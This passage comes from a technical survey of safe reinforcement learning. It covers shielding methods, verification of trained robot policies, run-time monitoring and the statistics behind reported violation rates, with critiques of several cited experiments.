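where γ is the discount factor for costs. With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.1, the expected cost could exceed the budget by 20, while the limits in the experiments were only 5 and 10. The bound holds throughout training, but early on Δ may be large, and nobody can measure it without knowing the true costs. With a table and enough exploration, Δ goes to zero. For neural networks, the convergence results that the paper cites need much stronger conditions. The bound also concerns the average over runs, so an agent can meet a limit of 10 by causing no cost in nine runs and a cost of 100 in the tenth.

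This bound also applies in random environments, but the theorem that ProSh can reach the best possible reward needs a deterministic one. After a random outcome, ProSh sets the new budget from the critic's estimates, and the agent cannot choose how to divide it. In the lift example, both levels would get a budget of 50%. With the robust shield, the agent could save its whole budget for the upper level if the short cut there earned far more reward, but with ProSh it could not.

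The researchers compared ProSh with five other methods on six simulated robot tasks, using three training runs for each:

| Task | Cost with ProSh | Reward with ProSh |
|---|---|---|
| Run fast under a speed limit (HalfCheetah) | Within the limit throughout | Matched or beat the other methods |
| Hop fast under a speed limit (Hopper) | Within the limit throughout | Below PPO-Saute, which was also safe |
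| Circle inside a boundary (two robots) | Within the limit after the first few steps | Above PPO-Saute, the only other safe method |
| Reach a goal among hazards (two robots) | Within the limit on average, but not reliably | Below two methods that broke the limit |

PPO-Saute, which also tracks a remaining safety budget, was safer than ProSh in the goal tasks but earned almost no reward.

### One method, three levels of knowledge

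ProSh limits a total cost, whereas *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) limits the probability of violating a temporal logic safety property, which an automaton tracks. The agent learns one policy for the task and a backup policy only for avoiding violations. The shield allows an action if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is below the limit for that step. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

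To keep the total risk within ε, the limits for all steps must add up to no more than ε. For example, the limit for step t can be 6ε/(π²(t + 1)²), counting from t = 0. If ε is 5%, the first step may carry a risk of 3%, but the tenth only 0.03%, so the shield soon allows almost no risk. In practice, RECREG can keep a running risk budget and subtract only the immediate risk of each step, which is less restrictive.

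How the shield estimates the risk depends on what the designer knows:

| Mode | Source of the risk estimate | When the safety guarantee takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Known transition probabilities | From the first step |
| Model-based | Frequencies observed so far | With high probability, once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough |
| Model-free | A learned critic | In the limit |

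Both learning modes assume that the risk of a dangerous action becomes apparent within a fixed number of steps, H. The model-based guarantee requires a number of visits that grows with (H/ε′)² times the number of states, where ε′ is the precision needed at each step. For the 108-cell office grid with H = 20 and ε′ = 1%, the formula gives about four billion visits for each state and action, including moves right beside the puddle, before counting a constant factor. The theorem shows that the method eventually becomes safe, but it does not guarantee this within a practical amount of training.

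RECREG did better in small simulated environments than this figure suggests. Averaged over ten runs, both learning modes met the required safety probability in almost all of them, with exceptions mainly in the larger ones. Goodall and Belardinelli also compared the exact mode with ProbShield, which knows the transition probabilities and divides a risk budget among the next states:

| Environment | Required safety | RECREG: safety | RECREG: reward | ProbShield: safety | ProbShield: reward |
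|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96% | 95.1% | −21.4 | 99.0% | −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 95% | 100% | 1.00 | 97.8% | 0.93 |
| Colour bombs | 99% | 99.7% | 26.3 | 98.5% | 19.0 |
| Small Pac-Man | 99% | 99.7% | 0.995 | 99.3% | 0.966 |

The two rates that fall short miss by no more than the reported margin of error. In theory, ProbShield allows the best safe policy, while RECREG's separate limit for each step may exclude it. RECREG still earned more reward in all four environments. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to ProbShield's larger set of choices, which makes learning harder.

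A deep version of RECREG uses DreamerV3, which learns a simulator from images, and estimates the risk of each action by simulating what would follow. In the submarine game Seaquest, one rule required the agent to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The agent earned more reward than the comparison agents and rarely broke the rule. Any guarantee for this version depends on the accuracy of the learned simulator.

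### Learning an abstract model

A shield's model needs only the facts that matter for safety. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) learn such a model from the agent's own runs. In their grid worlds, each observation records the type of terrain and which neighbouring cells contain pits. The agent's exact position does not matter, so experience in one cell also helps to model similar cells.

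The algorithm IOAlergia first arranges the recorded runs in a tree, where runs that begin the same way share a branch. It then merges points whose later observations are statistically similar, which turns the tree into a compact MDP. Finally, it converts the observed frequencies into transition probabilities. The program Tempest computes a shield from this MDP, the agent trains for another 1,000 episodes, and the cycle starts again.

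The first shield allows every action because there are no data yet. During training, the model treats untried actions as harmless, since blocking them would prevent the agent from ever learning what they do. For the final shield, Tappler and colleagues recommend treating untried actions as violations. Their method offers no guarantee during training and no bound on the errors in the learned model afterwards. Even with a perfect model, the shield under their settings looks only two steps ahead and allows actions that are up to 5% less likely to stay safe than the best one.

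Tappler and colleagues tested the method on 24 slippery grid worlds, with three layouts in eight sizes. In the "zigzag" layout, where the direct route runs past pits, the shield made no difference in the three smallest worlds. In the fourth, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded agents took about twice as long. In the two largest, unshielded agents still did not reach the goal consistently after 30,000 episodes. Shields also helped in the larger worlds with walls, but they had almost no effect in the third layout, where the best routes ran further from the pits. Results with shields varied more from run to run, and in the largest zigzag world some agents were still falling into pits often at the end of training. Tappler and colleagues suggest that the learned models had missed something relevant to safety.

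### Building safety into the policy

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* replaces the model of the environment with a short logic program about safety. In its main example, a car's sensors report an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, and a rule states that accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The shielded policy is

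π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s),

where P_π(safe | s) is the average safety of the original policy. Suppose the car would accelerate half the time and its other actions are perfectly safe. The average safety is then 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.64, and the shield cuts the probability of accelerating from 50% to 0.14/0.64, or about 22%. The risk of a crash falls from 36% to 16%.

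According to the safety program, the shielded policy is at least as safe as the original in every state. This guarantee holds from the start of training, but it is only relative to the original policy. The shield sets no upper limit on risk, and a 16% risk of a crash may still be far too high.

The approach has two advantages over yes-or-no blocking. It uses the sensor's probability directly, whereas an ordinary shield has to round 0.8 up to "obstacle" or 0.4 down to "no obstacle". The formula is also differentiable, so the training algorithm can calculate how a change to the policy would affect the shielded policy. Training penalizes the probability of unsafe actions, so the agent learns about these actions without having to try them. The method is guaranteed to converge to an optimal policy only with perfect safety information in every state, so the guarantee does not cover noisy sensors.

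The researchers trained agents to collect stars near fires, to play a version of Pac-Man and to drive a racing car. The sensors in the noisy tests were more than 99% accurate. Changes in violations over the whole of training and in final reward, averaged across the tasks, were:

| Comparison | Violations, perfect sensors | Violations, noisy sensors | Reward, perfect sensors | Reward, noisy sensors |
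|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against unshielded PPO | −50.2% | −51.3% | +0.5% | +4.5% |
| Against a yes-or-no shield | −25.7% | −24.5% | +4.8% | +6.5% |

In the racing task, the agent committed 18% more violations with the yes-or-no shield than without a shield, even with perfect sensors. The sensors measured where the grass was but not how fast the car was sliding towards it, and the agent relied on them completely.

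Planning further ahead would help with such problems, but the computation time rises steeply. In Pac-Man, planning two steps ahead instead of one cut the violation score from 0.82 to 0.65, and a third step cut it to 0.57. One evaluation of the logic program took 0.01 seconds for one step, 0.66 seconds for three and 27 seconds for four. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) adds that the rules for several steps can be cumbersome to write. The original method also works only with a fixed list of actions, so it cannot control a steering angle directly.

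### When the robot does not know where it is

Even when a shield has a good model, the robot's current state may be uncertain. Suppose the robot could be either at the coffee machine or on the polished cell to the right of the machine. Moving right is harmless from the machine but dangerous from the polished cell, so the shield has to block that move.

The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) keeps a list of every state the agent might be in and updates it after each action and observation. It allows an action only if, whichever list results, the agent can still avoid all unsafe states and reach its goal. Like an absolute shield, it needs no probabilities. If the designer has correctly specified the possible transitions and observations, the shield prevents every violation from the first episode. For a rule that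 only forbids certain states, this guarantee holds even if the designer includes transitions that never happen.

Carr and colleagues tested the shield on six grid tasks with hidden information, such as a rover with noisy readings of its position and battery. Over 5,000 training episodes, agents using the algorithm REINFORCE committed the following numbers of violations, with at most one per episode:

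| Setting | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The figures are averages over the six tasks. An agent whose shield is gradually phased out learns most of the safe behaviour itself, but the guarantee ends as soon as the shield can be off. Without a shield, giving the agent the list of possible states sped up learning but did not prevent violations.

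Shields also helped agents find rare rewards. In a maze of hidden traps, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield but reached the exit after about 47 steps with one. The benefit was much smaller when the agent had to escape from a faster robot. Collisions were unlikely even without a shield, and a shielded agent moving at random reached the exit only 8% of the time.

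### Continuous states

A real robot's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so a shield cannot list its states. One solution is to divide the state space into boxes and treat each box as a state in a safety game. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) samples a simulator to work out which boxes each action can lead to. This approach needs no equations of motion, but a finite sample can miss a rare outcome, and the shield would then allow an action it should block.

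The main obstacle is the number of boxes. With 100 intervals for each quantity, a cart-pole system with four quantities needs 100 million boxes. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) reduces this number by changing coordinates so that the boxes fit the motion better. For an object moving in circles, for instance, angle and radius would work better than x and y. The resulting shield's guarantees also hold for the original system. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) presents a tool that computes such shields automatically and stores them compactly as decision trees.

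Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis avoids boxes of this kind by calculating the region in which a system can stay safe forever, but the computation required also grows exponentially with the number of quantities. Goodall and Belardinelli use a less demanding calculation in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026). The designer supplies a simple backup controller and a region in which it can keep the system indefinitely. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a margin of error with each prediction, learns how the system moves. The shield allows an action if the backup controller could then very probably return the system to that region within a set number of steps while keeping it in safe states.

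As in RECREG, the limits for the individual steps add up to the total risk. The guarantee applies during training once the Gaussian process gives reliable margins of error, which Goodall and Belardinelli say usually happens quickly. They report no violations in their simulated control tasks. However, the method requires considerable prior knowledge of the system, because the designer must supply the backup controller and its safe region.

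Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, let the designer leave particular numbers in the model unknown. In their example, a train must stop before a point e on the track. With position x, speed v, acceleration A, braking rate B and T seconds between decisions, the shield allows the train to accelerate only if

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e.

The terms after x give the distance the train covers while accelerating and then the distance it needs to brake. At 20 metres per second, with T = 1 second and A and B both 1 metre per second squared, the train needs 241 metres of free track.

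The brakes may be weaker than specified. If the shield can rely on only half the specified braking rate, the train needs about 462 metres. As the shield measures the train's actual acceleration, it can raise the rate it relies on. At 90% of the specified rate, 266 metres are enough. Feng and colleagues prove the rule once, for every possible value of the unknown numbers, using a program that checks each logical step. They also prove that each update to the bounds is statistically sound, and that better information can never turn a state the shield considered safe into an unsafe one.

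The shield therefore starts out restrictive and becomes more permissive, while the probability of error stays within a fixed limit from the first step. Each estimate uses up part of that limit, and the agent can learn when a new one is worthwhile. The designer still has to choose the right form for the model. The version with uncertain brakes assumes that actual acceleration is a fixed linear function of the driver's command. If the brakes fade as they heat up, this assumption fails and the proof no longer applies to the train.

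## Checking the trained policy and the claims made for it

A policy that runs without a shield needs its own check. The simplest is to run the finished policy many times, feed the labels from each run to the formula's automaton, and count the runs that pass. For an STL formula, software computes the robustness of each run instead.

Tests can easily miss rare failures. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, examined six policies for balancing a pole on a cart, all with nearly perfect average scores. One failed within 200 steps from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting positions. A test of 1,000 runs has about one chance in 8,000 of including such a start. A designer would need about 25 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure, whereas a proof covers every starting position.

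### Checking single decisions

According to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026), the most mature tools examine one decision at a time. Suppose the robot's sensors show a puddle directly ahead, and each reading may be slightly wrong. The tool computes bounds on the network's outputs that hold for every reading within the margin of error. If the score for "forward" lies between −1 and 0.2 and the score for "left" between 0.4 and 1.1, "left" always scores higher, so the network never chooses "forward" for these readings. If the score for "forward" could reach 0.6, the ranges would overlap and the result would be inconclusive, so the tool would split the set of readings in two and check each half. In the worst case, the number of splits grows exponentially.

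Other tools map the whole region of inputs where the network chooses wrongly, which shows a designer where to retrain it. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map this region, while an approximate one found 91% of it in 13 seconds.

A policy can pass all these checks and still violate the formula. For example, moving right from column 2 of the polished floor would pass a one-step check, but the absolute shield had to block it.

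### Proofs about whole runs

To prove something about whole runs, the designer has to analyse the policy together with its environment. Manganaris and colleagues divide the methods for doing this into discrete abstraction, reachability analysis and certificate functions.

For example, a robot might start anywhere between 0 and 5 metres along a corridor. The office is between 7 and 8 metres, and the floor is wet from 10 metres onwards. At each step, the policy moves the robot half the remaining distance to the 8-metre mark, from x to 4 + x/2.

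Discrete abstraction divides the corridor into one-metre cells and records which cells the robot can reach from each one in a single step. A robot in the cell between 4 and 5 metres, for example, always moves to a point between 6 and 6.5 metres. Every path leads to the office cell within three steps, and the only move from there is back to the same cell. A model checker, a program that searches all the paths through a graph, can combine this graph of cells with the automaton for any LTL formula. Here it would prove both G ¬w and FG o.

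Reachability analysis tracks the set of positions the robot could occupy. The set begins as 0 to 5 metres and becomes 4 to 6.5, then 6 to 7.25, then 7 to 7.63. The robot therefore stays dry for three steps and is in the office by the third. With a neural policy, the software can usually compute only a set that is somewhat too large, and the excess grows with each step. The computed set may eventually include part of the wet floor even though the robot would never go there.

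A barrier certificate is a function B that is at most 0 at every starting position and above 0 on the wet floor. The policy must also never take the robot from a position where B is at most 0 to one where it is positive. In the corridor, B(x) = x − 9 works, because a robot at 9 metres or less moves to at most 4 + 9/2 = 8.5 metres. This proves G ¬w for every future step without tracing the robot's path. A Lyapunov function, which must decrease as the robot moves, proves in a similar way that the robot settles near a target.

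| Method | Formulas it supports | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete abstraction | Any LTL formula | Poor, because the number of cells multiplies with each state variable; one early study verified a simulated quadrotor moving in two dimensions |
| Reachability analysis | Mainly "reach this region and avoid that one"; some methods extend it to STL | Moderate; mostly small simulated systems, such as quadrotors and simplified cars |
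| Certificate functions | Mainly staying in a region or settling near a target | Best of the three, though checking a learned certificate is much harder than training it |

Researchers often train a neural network to serve as the certificate. Training tests the conditions only at sampled states, so the certificate may be invalid at others. A common remedy is to have a solver search for a state that breaks a condition, add that state to the training data and repeat. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) puts the practical limit of this procedure at about 12 state variables, although researchers have demonstrated neural certificates on tasks with 50 to 100. A certificate for a large system may therefore have passed a much weaker check.

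Newer methods try to avoid the repeated cycles. The method in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains on whole sets of states, so the certificate is valid as soon as training converges. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) offers a similar guarantee for systems with random disturbances, but its training method scales only to five dimensions. ReLU networks divide the state space into regions where the network is linear, and *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) reports that listing those regions takes most of the computing time.

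König and colleagues applied reachability analysis to decision trees instead of neural networks. A tree divides the state space into boxes and picks one action in each, which makes the reachable sets much easier to track. Even so, on cart-pole, which has just four state variables, their program could not prove that any of the six high-scoring policies was safe for 200 steps, and for one of them the proof covered only 27 steps.

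They then retrained a larger group of trees, starting half the practice runs from states that had led to violations. The average length of the proof rose from 64 steps to at least 93, compared with 85 when all practice runs began from ordinary starting states. Most attempts ended because the computer ran out of memory. The average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. The method did better on a task with two state variables, in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill. In 53 of 60 attempts, it produced a policy that provably reaches the top within 200 steps from every permitted start.

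Policies with memory, such as recurrent networks, are harder to verify. Marzari and colleagues point out that a verifier must consider every internal state that a real history could produce, and that nobody has an efficient way to list these states. They also note that most existing methods cannot handle transformers well.

### Falsification and monitoring

Falsification searches for a run that breaks the formula. An optimiser can vary the starting position to lower the STL robustness score until it becomes negative. This needs only a simulator, so it works on systems too complicated for a proof. But a failure may still exist even if the search finds none.

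A run-time monitor checks the robot's behavior against the formula while the robot is working. The coffee automaton can serve as a monitor by raising an alarm when it enters "violated", but by then the robot is already on the wet floor. Some monitors use a model to predict violations a few steps ahead. A monitor can stop the robot or call for help, but unlike a shield, it does not choose a safe action, and it checks only the run in progress.

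Manganaris and colleagues cite monitors that work on real robots with one or two arms. These monitors check for unusual states or use a vision-language model to detect when something has gone wrong. Monitors that check a logical formula are less specialised for the errors robot policies make.

### A verification study of a navigation robot

In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), He, Huang and colleagues trained a wheeled robot to reach a goal among eight cylinders in an arena 10 metres square. Their policy network has 26 inputs, 20 of them lidar distances, and outputs a forward speed and a turning speed. The hidden layers have only 26 units each, because the verification program, POLAR, needs a compact network.

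The property requires the robot to stay more than 0.4 metres from every obstacle over one control step if each input is wrong by at most 0.01. POLAR computes guaranteed bounds on the two outputs. The researchers then simulate the nine combinations of the outputs' lowest, middle and highest values. The state passes if none of the combinations leads to a collision. This takes 2.5 seconds per state on ten processor threads, or 3.8 minutes for a run of about 90 states.

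They compared several learning methods in simulation:

| Method | Runs with a collision | Average cost | States that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, no safety limit | 15.0% | – | 98.4% |
| RCPO, limits the average cost | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% |
| VIA, limits the cost of the worst tenth of runs | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% |

He and colleagues, who developed VIA, point out that RCPO had the lowest cost but a lower pass rate than VIA, so a policy with a low cost can still be risky. The pass rate can also be misleading, since TD3 passed more often than RCPO but collided almost four times as often.

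### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a policy commits no violations in 500 independent runs. If its true violation rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.6%, so the test shows with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 0.6%. In general, the upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of runs, provided none has a violation. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 runs without a violation.

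Guo and colleagues report violation rates of 0.00 ± 0.00 for GenZ-LTL on several formulas. A rate of 0.4% would also round to 0.00. The "± 0.00" describes how much the results varied, so it is zero whenever no test has a violation, however few runs there were.

Many researchers train five policies from different random seeds and run each one 100 times. If all 500 runs are clean, the average violation rate of the five policies is below 0.6%, with the same confidence as before. Each single policy has only its own 100 runs as evidence, which allow a rate of up to 3%. The evidence about the training method is weaker still, because even if 45% of training runs produced a faulty policy, there would be a 5% chance that all five were good.

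The runs also have to differ. If the policy and the simulator are both deterministic, 50 runs from the same starting state provide no more information than one.

For an endless task, the length of the runs also matters. Suppose the 500 clean runs lasted 1,000 steps each. If the risk is the same at every step, the risk per step is below about six in a million, again with 95% confidence. At ten steps per second, a robot at that upper limit would break its rule about five times a day.

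Finite runs alone cannot confirm that a robot will patrol forever, because a robot that has completed laps for 1,000 steps may stop at the next one. Knowledge of the environment can sometimes fill the gap. For example, if the policy and the environment are known to be deterministic, a robot that returns to the same cell with the automaton in the same state will repeat that loop forever. If the loop contains an accepting state, the run satisfies the formula.

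### Questions to ask about a paper

1. Who supplies the labels? In SpecRLBench, Guo and colleagues take them from the simulator's true state, which a robot with a camera cannot do.
2. Who supplies the model? A method may need exact probabilities, a list of possible transitions or equations of motion.
3. Does the guarantee cover training? A proof about the finished policy does not rule out accidents while it was learning.
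4. Is the guarantee absolute, probabilistic or true only in the limit? It also matters whether it limits the risk of a violation or only an average cost.
5. Does the experiment meet the theorem's assumptions? A convergence proof for Q-learning with a table, for example, does not cover a neural network.
6. How many policies, runs and starting positions are behind each figure?
7. Do the tasks go beyond coloured zones and grids? The robot arm in SpecRLBench moves to coloured regions but does not grasp anything. Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Gait-Aware Quadruped Locomotion with Temporal Logic Specifications*, went further by using STL to specify how a simulated four-legged robot should walk, trot and bound.

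The fourth and fifth questions matter for *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2026), which presents a method for enforcing STL formulas during training. In one simulated task, the agent had to visit a moving charger at least once in every 90 steps, and it satisfied the formula 99.56% of the time. A theorem limits how late the agent can be, but that limit depends on how far the software had to relax the constraint, which the theorem does not limit. The method also assumes that the agent can immediately move in any direction, which is true of the simulated agent but not of a car.

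### A trial on a real robot

He and colleagues also tested VIA on a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot, in a laboratory with the same layout as the simulation. The robot reached its goal in 90% of 500 trials and collided in 8%. They had trained the policy with a cost limit and no logic formula, but the task is easy to write as the formula ¬k U g, where k means "has collided" and g means "at the goal".

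The safety check takes its labels from a map of the obstacles and predicts each move with a standard model of a wheeled robot. Both the map and the model are easy to supply in a laboratory that copies a known layout. Training took place in simulation, without a guarantee. The bounds on the network's outputs always hold for input errors of up to 0.01. The rest of the check tests nine sampled actions over one step, and He and colleagues state that it does not prove safety over whole runs.

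The check's weakest point is its assumptions. Collisions rose from 1.7% in simulation to 8% in the laboratory, but the share of states that passed the check hardly changed, from 99.1% to 99.2%. He and colleagues interpret the steady pass rate as a sign that the policy keeps its safety margins in the real world. It seems more likely that the check leaves out whatever caused the extra collisions. For example, the check assumes that the robot carries out each action immediately, although He and colleagues mention delays in its response.

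A pass rate of 99.2% also makes the policy seem safer than it is, because it counts states rather than runs. With 90 states in a run, the 0.8% of states that fail would be enough to put one failed state in about seven of every ten runs.

If the 500 trials were independent, 40 collisions imply a true collision rate of roughly 6% to 11%. The simulation results rest on less evidence, with five trained policies and ten fixed pairs of start and goal. He and colleagues report a simulated success rate of 98.3% ± 4.9 and describe the 4.9 as the standard deviation across seeds. But five averages with that mean, none above 100%, cannot have a standard deviation of more than about 3.9, so the 4.9 must have been calculated another way.

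The trial goes beyond coloured zones, since a physical robot had to steer around solid obstacles using lidar. But its logical task has only one goal, one thing to avoid and no required order of visits, which makes it simpler than most tasks in SpecRLBench.
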